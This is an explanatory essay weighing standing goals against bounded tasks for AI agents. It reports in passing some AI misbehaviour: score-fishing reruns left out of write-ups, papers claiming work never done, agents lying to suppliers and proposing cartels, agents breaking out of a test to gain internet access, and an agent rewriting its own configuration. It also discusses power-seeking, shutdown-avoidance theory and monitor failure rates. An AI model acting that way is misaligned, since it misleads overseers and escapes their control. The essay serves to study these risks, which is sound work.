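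A different argument comes from computer security, where an attacker's agent can probe a company's systems at any hour. Defenders therefore need software that runs continuously, rather than on a schedule, and can respond without waiting for a person. But this software doesn't need much freedom. It could watch a network for years with a short list of permitted responses, such as blocking an account or disconnecting a computer. More freedom would help mainly against attacks that nobody foresaw when writing the list.

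Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives a reason to expect AI systems to become more autonomous, whether or not that is wise. It compares agents with tools, meaning AI systems that only give people information. Agents have an obvious commercial advantage because they can act without waiting for a person. Gwern argues that they should also be better at learning. An agent can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run, how long to think and when to look something up, so it should give better answers than a system that takes whatever data it receives.

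The leading AI companies now sell agents, so Gwern's prediction has held up well, but most of those agents still do bounded tasks. An agent with a shell, a browser and a clear assignment already has both of the advantages Gwern describes. Agents beat tools for the reasons Gwern gives, but much less of the argument applies to whether an agent with a standing goal beats one that gets a new task every day.

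### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude models had written over 11 days in August. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the difficulty was in rewriting the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, including the many that mathematicians skip. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to do this since 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

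According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, for example by asking them to finish a particular theorem soon. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of the main library of Lean mathematics, and produced about six billion tokens of output.

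The agents showed that they could divide up a very large problem as they went along. Nobody gave them a list of 29,500 theorems, and their plans changed repeatedly. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a step another agent had expected to take days depended on a result the project had estimated would take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to finish an important theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

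Earlier attempts had failed, however. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me divides a project into "cards", each containing one statement to prove, and keeps a map of which statements depend on which. The agents used the map to decide what to attempt next. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early.

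The long autonomous run worked once it consisted of thousands of small bounded tasks. The whole project was also a bounded task, since Lean would either accept a proof of one particular statement or reject it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The run is strong evidence that agents can work for days and choose their own sub-tasks, but much weaker evidence about how they would pursue standing goals, because they never had to decide what was worth doing or when to stop.

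### Hundreds of results from separate problems

Short bounded tasks have already produced much new mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model received a single prompt for most of them.

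Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens used to find an earlier set of ten results cost about $2,000, or $200 each, although people then worked with the model to write up the arguments.

The model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems. That rate would frustrate anyone who had to supervise every attempt, but here a failed attempt just ended. Because the problems were separate, OpenAI could also run many attempts without giving any of them a broad aim. People spent their effort collecting well-stated problems beforehand and reading the answers afterwards.

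Reading these papers may be the harder part to speed up. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them, they could do all sorts of new things with those ideas, some practical. A more autonomous system would produce more papers for the same mathematicians to understand. It would relieve the shortage of attention only if people also let AI models understand and apply the ideas for them, an option Aaronson mentions without much enthusiasm.

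Some work falls between a precise problem and a standing goal. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Sumner left all the mathematical choices to the model, which began by generating and trying 650 ideas. Over two sessions, it found a new lower bound related to the problem. Sumner chose the problem but did not need to know how to divide up the work.

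### Research without a fixed answer

Mathematics suits bounded tasks unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Most research has no such check, so an agent that chooses its own direction should be most useful there, but the results so far have been poor.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether models could match a discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains. Epoch AI lowered this to 15% after accounting for much slower training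 and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves, and an agent saves its owner little attention if checking its work takes as long as doing it.

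In a different experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. It had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model and additional computing for experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed the results and, on a scale from 1 to 6, gave one of its papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

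The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents gave up on those ideas too quickly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five because its first method had shown some basic positive results. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in data and, when these failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work.

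More time would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts did. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

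Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. But a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. In a larger study, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished research directions from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, and gave each to nine agents with no time limit. The scientists had written down what a successful follow-up paper would need. None of the 135 papers met all of these conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

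The agents in all three studies had a set question and a standard for a finished answer. They failed at deciding which idea to pursue, when to abandon it and whether the result was good. An agent with a standing goal would have to make these decisions more often and also decide which questions were worth asking. For now, extra running time does not replace a person who chooses the direction and looks at the evidence from time to time.

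How long this will remain true is uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), expect quick progress where a computer can verify success, such as in making AI systems run more efficiently. They do not expect that alone to lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge being known for taking a particular side in this debate.

Agents also show signs of improving at the harder kind of work. In Lee and colleagues' study, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the honesty check, while six of the nine agents had none that passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, so the model's lead may be somewhat inflated. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents spend days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, though none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.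 In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Replacing a standing goal with a series of tasks

An owner can get much of the benefit of a standing goal by breaking it into bounded tasks as the work proceeds. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes an uninterrupted 25-hour run in which an OpenAI model built a design program from an empty folder, using about 13 million tokens and writing about 30,000 lines of code. Choi gave the model a written specification and had it plan the work as small milestones, each with its own tests. It had to fix any failure before moving on. It also kept a log of its decisions, so that Choi could leave for hours and still understand what had happened.

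The owner of the online shop could do something similar. Every Monday, the agent might report last week's sales and suggest three things to try. The owner would choose one, set a $200 spending limit and end the task on Sunday. This would take perhaps an hour a week, and the shop would sometimes miss an opportunity that appeared on a Wednesday. But the owner could reject a plan to write fake reviews before the agent carried it out.

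The weekly review would also catch ordinary mistakes, which are still common. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

The arrangement works only while the owner keeps paying attention. After ten Mondays without problems, the owner might start approving the agent's first suggestion without reading it, or write a short program that approves it automatically. The agent would then have a standing goal, even though every task still had an end date. Other proposals try to build the limit into the AI system itself, so that less depends on the owner's attention.

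### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed one such limit in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He suggested building "tool AI", which works out what action would best achieve an aim, explains its answer and leaves the action to a person. Google Maps, for example, finds and displays a good route but does not drive the car, so the user can ignore a route they dislike.

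A tool for the online shop might calculate that a $200 advertisement would bring in more customers than a price cut, and show the owner its reasoning, but the owner would still have to buy the advertisement. This approach is slower than open-ended autonomy and uses a lot of the attention that autonomy is supposed to save. It also depends on the owner being able to judge the advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied later in 2012 that people might not be able to tell whether a plan from a much more capable system was safe.

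Users can also easily turn a tool into an agent with a short program that carries out each recommendation, reports the result and requests the next one. Auto-GPT did roughly this with GPT-4 about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and later models in similar loops have done much better. The separation between advising and acting therefore depends on whoever controls the tool. It could still be useful inside a company that enforces it, just as a company may let an accountant prepare payments but not send them.

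### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether very capable AI has to be a single agent. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI services that each do a particular kind of job within limits on time and resources. Some of the services develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving and eventually do any job that a single highly capable agent could do, without any part of it pursuing a long-term aim.

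The shop could use one service to write advertisements, another to forecast sales and a third to draft contracts with suppliers. Each would start when the owner called it and stop when it finished. The main drawback is that the owner would have to coordinate them. An advertisement might promise delivery in two days while a draft contract named a supplier that needs five, and the owner would have to notice. A single agent that handled both jobs would be more likely to catch the conflict.

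One general model can now do all three of those jobs, so developers have less reason to build a separate system for each than Drexler's picture suggests. But a general model can still work as a set of services if each copy gets a narrow assignment. The Fermat project did something like this when some agents proved individual cards and others checked the statements.

Coordination could also be a service, with a busy owner asking a planning service to call the others. But a planner that does this every day to make the shop grow is an agent with a standing goal. Drexler accepted that people could build agents from services, but argued that they would not need to. The October mathematics results support his argument for problems that people can state clearly. The forgotten invoice is a small counterexample, because a service that waits for a request would never have found it.

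### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal would remove goals from the AI system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world rather than act in it. One of its two main parts produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the evidence, the system should keep all of them and give a less confident answer.

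The system should also treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as evidence that it is true. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, and Bengio and colleagues worry that it may pick up the writers' goals along with their knowledge. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did.

This design gives up independent action. A Scientist AI could suggest which experiment would best distinguish two theories, but a person would have to decide whether to run it. The design is also hard to build, because no computer can consider every possible theory. A neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and the safety of the answers would depend on how good the approximation was.

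A user could also build an agent from a Scientist AI. The user's program would query the model for the action most likely to make the shop grow, carry it out, add the result to the data and repeat. The Scientist AI itself would not need to change, because the goal would be in the program around it. Using a model without goals therefore protects against the model developing its own aims, but not against a person supplying a bad goal.

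Bengio and colleagues expect other people to build agents, and propose using the Scientist AI to check them. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a control program would block the action if the probability was too high. The owner could then keep some of the benefits of an agent while a system without goals checked its plans. But the owner would have to leave the check in place, and the Scientist AI would have to be good at predicting the consequences of a very capable agent's actions.

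In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, with about $30 million to develop the idea. Its first step was to demonstrate the method using open-source models. Bengio hoped this would persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. He told the *Guardian* that the checking system would have to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitored. A cheaper substitute is to have one ordinary model check another, but the two may share weaknesses, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's shop.

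## Why might a standing goal be more dangerous than a list of tasks?

Weekly reviews, advisory tools and separate services all take up an owner's time or cause missed opportunities, so they are worth using only if a standing goal adds real danger. One ordinary danger is that an agent that does more has more chances to make a mistake. A more disputed danger is what a capable agent might do to keep pursuing its goal.

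### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error each time it acts. The chance that it gets through n actions without one is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% over 10 actions, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. If the agent acted every two minutes, it would take 720 actions a day and would be slightly more likely than not to make a serious error on its first day.

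This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors often come in clusters, because one misunderstanding can spoil hundreds of decisions. An agent might make no errors in nine runs out of ten, but misunderstand something in the tenth and have a 1% chance of error per action. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%. Only about 10% of its 1,000-action runs would contain a serious error, but each of those would contain about ten. The owner might see nine good runs and start to trust the agent just before the bad one.

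Errors can also cause further errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out that an inaccurate model in a simple system may only pick the wrong tool, but in a system that takes many steps its errors can cascade. The agent running the online shop might mistake a month's sales for a week's and, acting sensibly on that figure, order four times too much stock. It might then run short of cash and cut prices to raise some.

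Splitting the work into tasks helps because a person can check each result before the next task builds on it. Splitting alone does not reduce the number of errors, since a hundred tasks of ten actions each still add up to 1,000 actions, with the same 63% chance of a serious error. If the checks caught 90% of errors, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 10%.

An owner can add similar checks to a standing goal, and agents catch some of their own mistakes, as the AI Village agent did when it rechecked its 558 bets. But a standing goal has no natural stopping point where someone has to review the work. Late checks also do little good when an action can't be undone, such as sending an email to every customer.

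### When the goal describes the wrong thing

An agent that never made a mistake could still do harm, because "make this online shop grow" leaves out most of what the owner wants. Suppose that the agent measures growth by monthly revenue. The shop sells candles that cost it $12 each, and lower prices attract more buyers. With some invented but plausible figures, its options might look like this:

| Price | Candles sold per month | Revenue | Profit |
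|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 500 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| $18 | 600 | $10,800 | $3,600 |
| $14 | 900 | $12,600 | $1,800 |
| $10 | 1,500 | $15,000 | −$3,000 |

Cutting the price to $18 costs the owner $400 a month, which might be worth it for 100 extra sales. An agent that pursued revenue harder would cut the price to $10, and the shop would use up its $10,000 in a little over three months while reporting record revenue.

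If the owner named profit as the goal instead, the agent could raise it by refusing refunds or writing flattering reviews, much as some Vending-Bench agents raised their bank balances by lying to suppliers. The owner could ban both tactics, but the agent might find another that the owner had not thought to ban.

A more capable agent can make this problem worse because it can consider more options. If it considers ten thousand ways to raise profit instead of three, it is more likely to find one that raises the profit figure without helping the shop, and it will choose that one if it scores best. Bounded tasks have the same flaw, but they limit how much the agent has to do. If the task were to sell 600 candles this month, the agent could cut the price to $18 and stop there.

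Researchers call this problem misspecification, and simple AI systems provide many examples. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomato plants. The agent put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry plants, and stopped watering them.

A related problem, goal misgeneralisation, can arise even when the designers reward the right thing. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a game, but it had partly learned to pursue the keys themselves. When its designers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

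Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the more alarming arguments about AI, replies that these systems were very simple and that language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone on Earth tumours so that it could test drugs on them. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

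This is a good reply to the idea that a capable AI would follow its instructions so literally that the result is disastrous. But a model can understand what people want and still do something else, as Claude Opus 5 did when it proposed price cartels in Vending-Bench. Price-fixing in a simulation is far less serious than Russell's cancer trial, so it supports a worry about everyday misconduct much more than one about catastrophe.

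### Why an agent might want money and time

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps the agent achieve its other aims. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals unless their designers prevented it. He called these tendencies "basic drives".

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the argument from two claims. One is that an AI system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so people should not expect a very intelligent system to share their values. The other is that many different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same things. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping its present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

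An agent running a shop cannot raise next month's sales if somebody switches it off this month, so it has a reason to keep running even if it has no fear of death. The same reasoning might lead it to save money for server bills or make a backup copy of itself. Bostrom prefers not to call such goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. He compares them to filing a tax return, which most people do only to avoid trouble with their other plans.

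A modest goal does not necessarily remove these incentives. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99% sure it had succeeded. Another inspection might raise this to 99.9%, and another to 99.99%. Each gain is smaller than the last but still greater than zero, so an agent that cared only about the probability of success would keep inspecting and acquire more resources to do so.

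The argument assumes that further testing doesn't interfere with anything the agent cares about. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a counterexample, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own intelligence would only delay the milk. A well-designed bounded task can similarly discourage such preparation if it includes a deadline, a spending limit and a level of confidence that counts as enough. A standing goal usually leaves plenty of time to benefit from preparation, so the shop's agent has more reason than the milk agent to build up reserves.

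Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI system that turned the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026 without any such consequences. That shows only that a very hard goal does not automatically lead to extreme behaviour, since a proof also gives the system a clear point at which to stop.

### The power-seeking theorems

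Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments were informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical result about when keeping options open is the best strategy. The agent in the proof moves between states, such as "on" and "off", and receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest possible total reward.

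An agent can have reason to stay on even if it does not value its own survival. Suppose it will end up permanently in one of four states: off, selling candles, selling soap or selling books. If each state is equally likely to be the one its reward function ranks highest, there is a three in four chance that the best state requires staying on. With 99 states that require being on and only one "off" state, the chance would be 99%.

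The theorem holds even if the four outcomes aren't equally likely. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider all the ways of assigning them to the outcomes. Four different rewards can go to four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on "off" in six of them and on one of the other outcomes in 18. In the theorem, "most" reward functions means most of these rearrangements.

More generally, if the futures available after action A include a copy of those available after action B, with the states relabeled, then A is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as B. The off state has only one future, and almost any other state has at least that many.

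Turner and colleagues also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

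In the small example, suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets the reward for "off", which averages 1/2. An agent that can still choose between candles, soap and books gets the largest of three random numbers, which averages 3/4. The second agent therefore has more power, although it may be no better off if its reward function favours being off.

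### Objections to the theorems

The theorem is correct, but it supports much weaker conclusions about real AI systems than the phrase "tend to seek power" suggests. Thorstad first objects that keeping options open is very different from taking power away from humanity. Thorstad could use money for many goals but would not rob a bank, even if escape were certain, out of concern for other people's welfare and the law. An argument that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe has to show that agents would want power enough to accept terrible harm to people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but do not prove it.

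Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If "off" in the example above became nine different dreams, nine of the agent's 12 possible outcomes would be dreams, and by the same counting it would be best to enter Dreamland three times in four. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, designers have an easy way to make agents retire. If a sensible agent would treat all nine dreams as roughly the same, the counting is a poor guide, and the original result gives little reason to expect agents to avoid being switched off.

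Thorstad's last objection is that designers do not choose an agent's values at random. There may be many crimes a person could commit against an old lady trying to cross the street and only one way to help her, but that does not make a decent person likely to commit a crime. Similarly, training makes some values much more likely than others. This is probably the most important objection, but it depends on training working reasonably well, and the agents with the bucket and the keys show two ways training can fail.

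Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds only weak support for Bostrom's view. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Something can therefore be useful to have without being rational to pursue. People may also overlook what an agent would have to give up. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculations to take over the world.

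Gallow calculates which choices random desires would favour and finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but it is not the same as self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends a game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette can lead to more choices, so the bias favours it. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence claim is "mostly false", although the true parts may still give some reason to worry.

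Other philosophers disagree about how much remains. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do.

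Trained AI systems also differ from optimal policies. Training adjusts a model towards behaviour that earned reward in the past, but the resulting model may be far from optimal and may not be trying to get reward. Turner and colleagues left this gap to future work, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a cost.

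Some recent behaviour fits the theory. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate a group of OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in 2026, reported that the agents worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. An owner cannot determine from the theorems alone how likely a particular model is to do this, but they are a good reason to test for it, especially if the agent's goal has no end date and a shutdown would always interrupt something.

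### How goals can drift

An agent that protected its goal too well would be hard to correct. A long-running agent can also gradually stop pursuing the goal its owner gave it.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents an explicit goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model drifted to some extent. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the preceding text got longer, the models became more likely to copy patterns from it, and drift increased along with this tendency.

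Newer models drift less, but only under some conditions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, repeated the trading test and found that recent models mostly kept to their goals, even under deliberate pressure. The researchers then started the same models partway through a job, with the record of a weaker agent that had already begun to drift. Many of them continued drifting, and of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

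The result matters for standing goals because a long-running agent relies on its earlier notes. If the shop's owner replaced the model after six months, the new model would inherit the notes, along with any bad habits recorded in them. With a list of separate tasks, the owner can easily avoid this by starting each task with fresh instructions and only the notes it needs.

A hundred thousand tokens is also a short run by the standards of late 2026. Choi's 25-hour programming run used about 13 million tokens, although some of these may have been the same text sent repeatedly. Good results over 100,000 tokens are therefore encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in its sixth month of operation.

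Drift can have simple causes. An agent's software may shorten its history and leave out an instruction. One agent lost an instruction to ask first in this way and began deleting its user's emails. Agents can also change their own instructions. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent running on OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

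Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety check on an open-ended system can go out of date. They use Hughes and colleagues' sense of "open-ended", meaning that the system's output keeps surprising an observer. They treat an output as acceptable if the harm an observer expects from it at the time is no greater than some limit. Even if the next output passes this test, a later one may not, so passing in January is weak evidence that the system's output will be acceptable in June.

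This argument applies less to an agent that does much the same work every week. If the shop's agent spent months restocking candles and answering routine questions, its behavior in January would be fairly good evidence of how it would behave in June. That evidence would become less useful if the agent began negotiating loans or writing its own software, because the owner would never have seen it do those things.

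Drift and self-protection are partly competing worries, because an agent that strongly protected its goals would resist drift. Experiments so far provide more evidence of drift. But drift is not reassuring in itself, since an agent could drift towards a new goal and then protect that one.

### Supervision spread too thin

An owner who noticed these problems early could correct most of them, but the number of actions an agent takes can grow much faster than the time people have to read about them.

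Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. An agent that takes 720 actions a day would need six hours of review a day, and ten such agents would need 60 hours. The owner could read a random 5% of the actions instead. If an agent did the same bad thing 20 times, the owner would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one instance. If it did something bad only once, the chance would be 5%. Random checks are therefore fairly good at finding habits, such as spamming customers, but poor at finding a single disastrous payment. They also rely on the agent behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

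Sheth and colleagues suggest a layered system in which an automatic monitor that is cheap to run screens every action and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor or to a person. This would help a great deal, but it can still produce many false alarms and miss some serious errors. Ten agents would take 7,200 actions a day, of which about seven would be serious errors at a rate of 0.1%. A monitor that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions would raise about 78 alarms a day. Only about one in 12 would be real, and the monitor would miss roughly two serious errors every three days.

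A person who dismisses 11 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing them all. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that people are more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right. An owner could therefore supervise a better agent less carefully than a worse one, even while giving the better one access to more money.

An action may also be hard to understand on its own. If the shop's agent cancels a supplier's contract in its fifth month, the reason might be in a note from its second month about a late delivery. Sheth and colleagues warn that small early changes can build up until nobody can work out why a system did something. Repeating the run may not help, because customers and suppliers would not behave exactly the same way again.

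An AI's work on a standing goal is much harder to judge than a finished task, because there is no finished result that the owner can test instead of reading every step.

### Do these dangers justify a ban?

Some researchers conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous AI. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, state this conclusion in their paper's title, as do Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025). Sheth and colleagues argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, and their position, like the others, is narrower than it sounds.

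| | What they oppose | What they would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance | Agents over which people keep some control |
| Adewumi and colleagues | AI that can develop its own objectives, without responsible human oversight | Autonomous AI with responsible human oversight |
| Sheth and colleagues | Deploying open-ended agents before addressing their risks | Continued development, with limits that depend on the use |

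Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems on five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher levels let the model choose between paths, select tools and control whether the program continues, and at the highest it creates and runs new code. The researchers considered how more autonomy would affect values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and found that several risks grow as people give up control. For example, an agent connected to a bank account can buy things for its owner, but it can also empty the account.

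This is a convincing argument for caution, but a rising risk does not by itself justify a ban. Giving an employee a company credit card also increases the risk of fraud, and most companies respond with a spending limit. Mitchell and colleagues find that some benefits, such as usefulness to people with disabilities, can grow with autonomy. Their case for a ban therefore depends on their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit over a system that people partly control. The success of bounded tasks in mathematics gives this claim some support. The forgotten invoice is not evidence against it, because OpenAI's dot did not need full autonomy to find it.

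The highest level on the scale could include many ordinary products, because coding agents such as Codex routinely write and run new code. The fuller definition, which refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", would exclude a coding agent confined to one folder, as long as the limits hold. The scale also leaves out how long an agent runs and who chooses its tasks, so an agent could have a standing goal for years without reaching the highest level.

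Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should stay in control, citing a false alarm in 1980 when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident is a strong argument against letting a computer launch nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every small purchase an AI system makes, such as candle wax.

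Adewumi and colleagues use a different scale with three levels: achieving objectives that people set, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing new objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it reaches the third level without responsible human oversight. Their 12 arguments against full autonomy include existential threats, deception, security weaknesses, job losses and blind trust, and they reject the idea that it would become acceptable after some date.

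Many of these arguments apply to AI in general. A biased hiring system can harm applicants even if it does only one bounded task, and job losses do not require a machine that sets its own objectives. The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition, since few people would defend autonomy without *responsible* oversight. Adewumi and colleagues explicitly accept autonomous AI with proper oversight, so the practical question is what oversight would be enough, which they leave to developers and others in each field.

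The same agent can count as fully autonomous under one definition but not the other. Suppose the owner lets the agent write and run any code on the shop's servers, but still sets its goal and reads a careful report every week. Mitchell and colleagues would object if the agent's code could get around the owner's limits. Adewumi and colleagues might accept the arrangement, because the owner set the objective and supervises the agent. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a ban on "full autonomy" covers such an agent before anyone could follow it.

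Sheth and colleagues come closest to addressing standing goals because they are concerned with systems that change over long periods. They argue that a developer cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety all at once. They call for addressing the risks before further development, but later state that development should not face broad constraints. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine, and they want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. Their case for conditions on deployment is the easiest of the three positions to apply.

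A stronger case for prohibition would have to show that an agent could cause severe and irreversible harm, that its owner could not reliably limit or stop it, and that bounded tasks would provide most of the same benefits. Whether all three are true depends on the model and what it can access. For an agent that can spend $50 a week on candles, a limit is probably enough. For a system that might be able to copy itself or override its controls, Mitchell and colleagues' demand for proof that it cannot escape its limits would amount to a ban until somebody could provide that proof.

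## What harm have autonomous agents done, and how much worse could it get?

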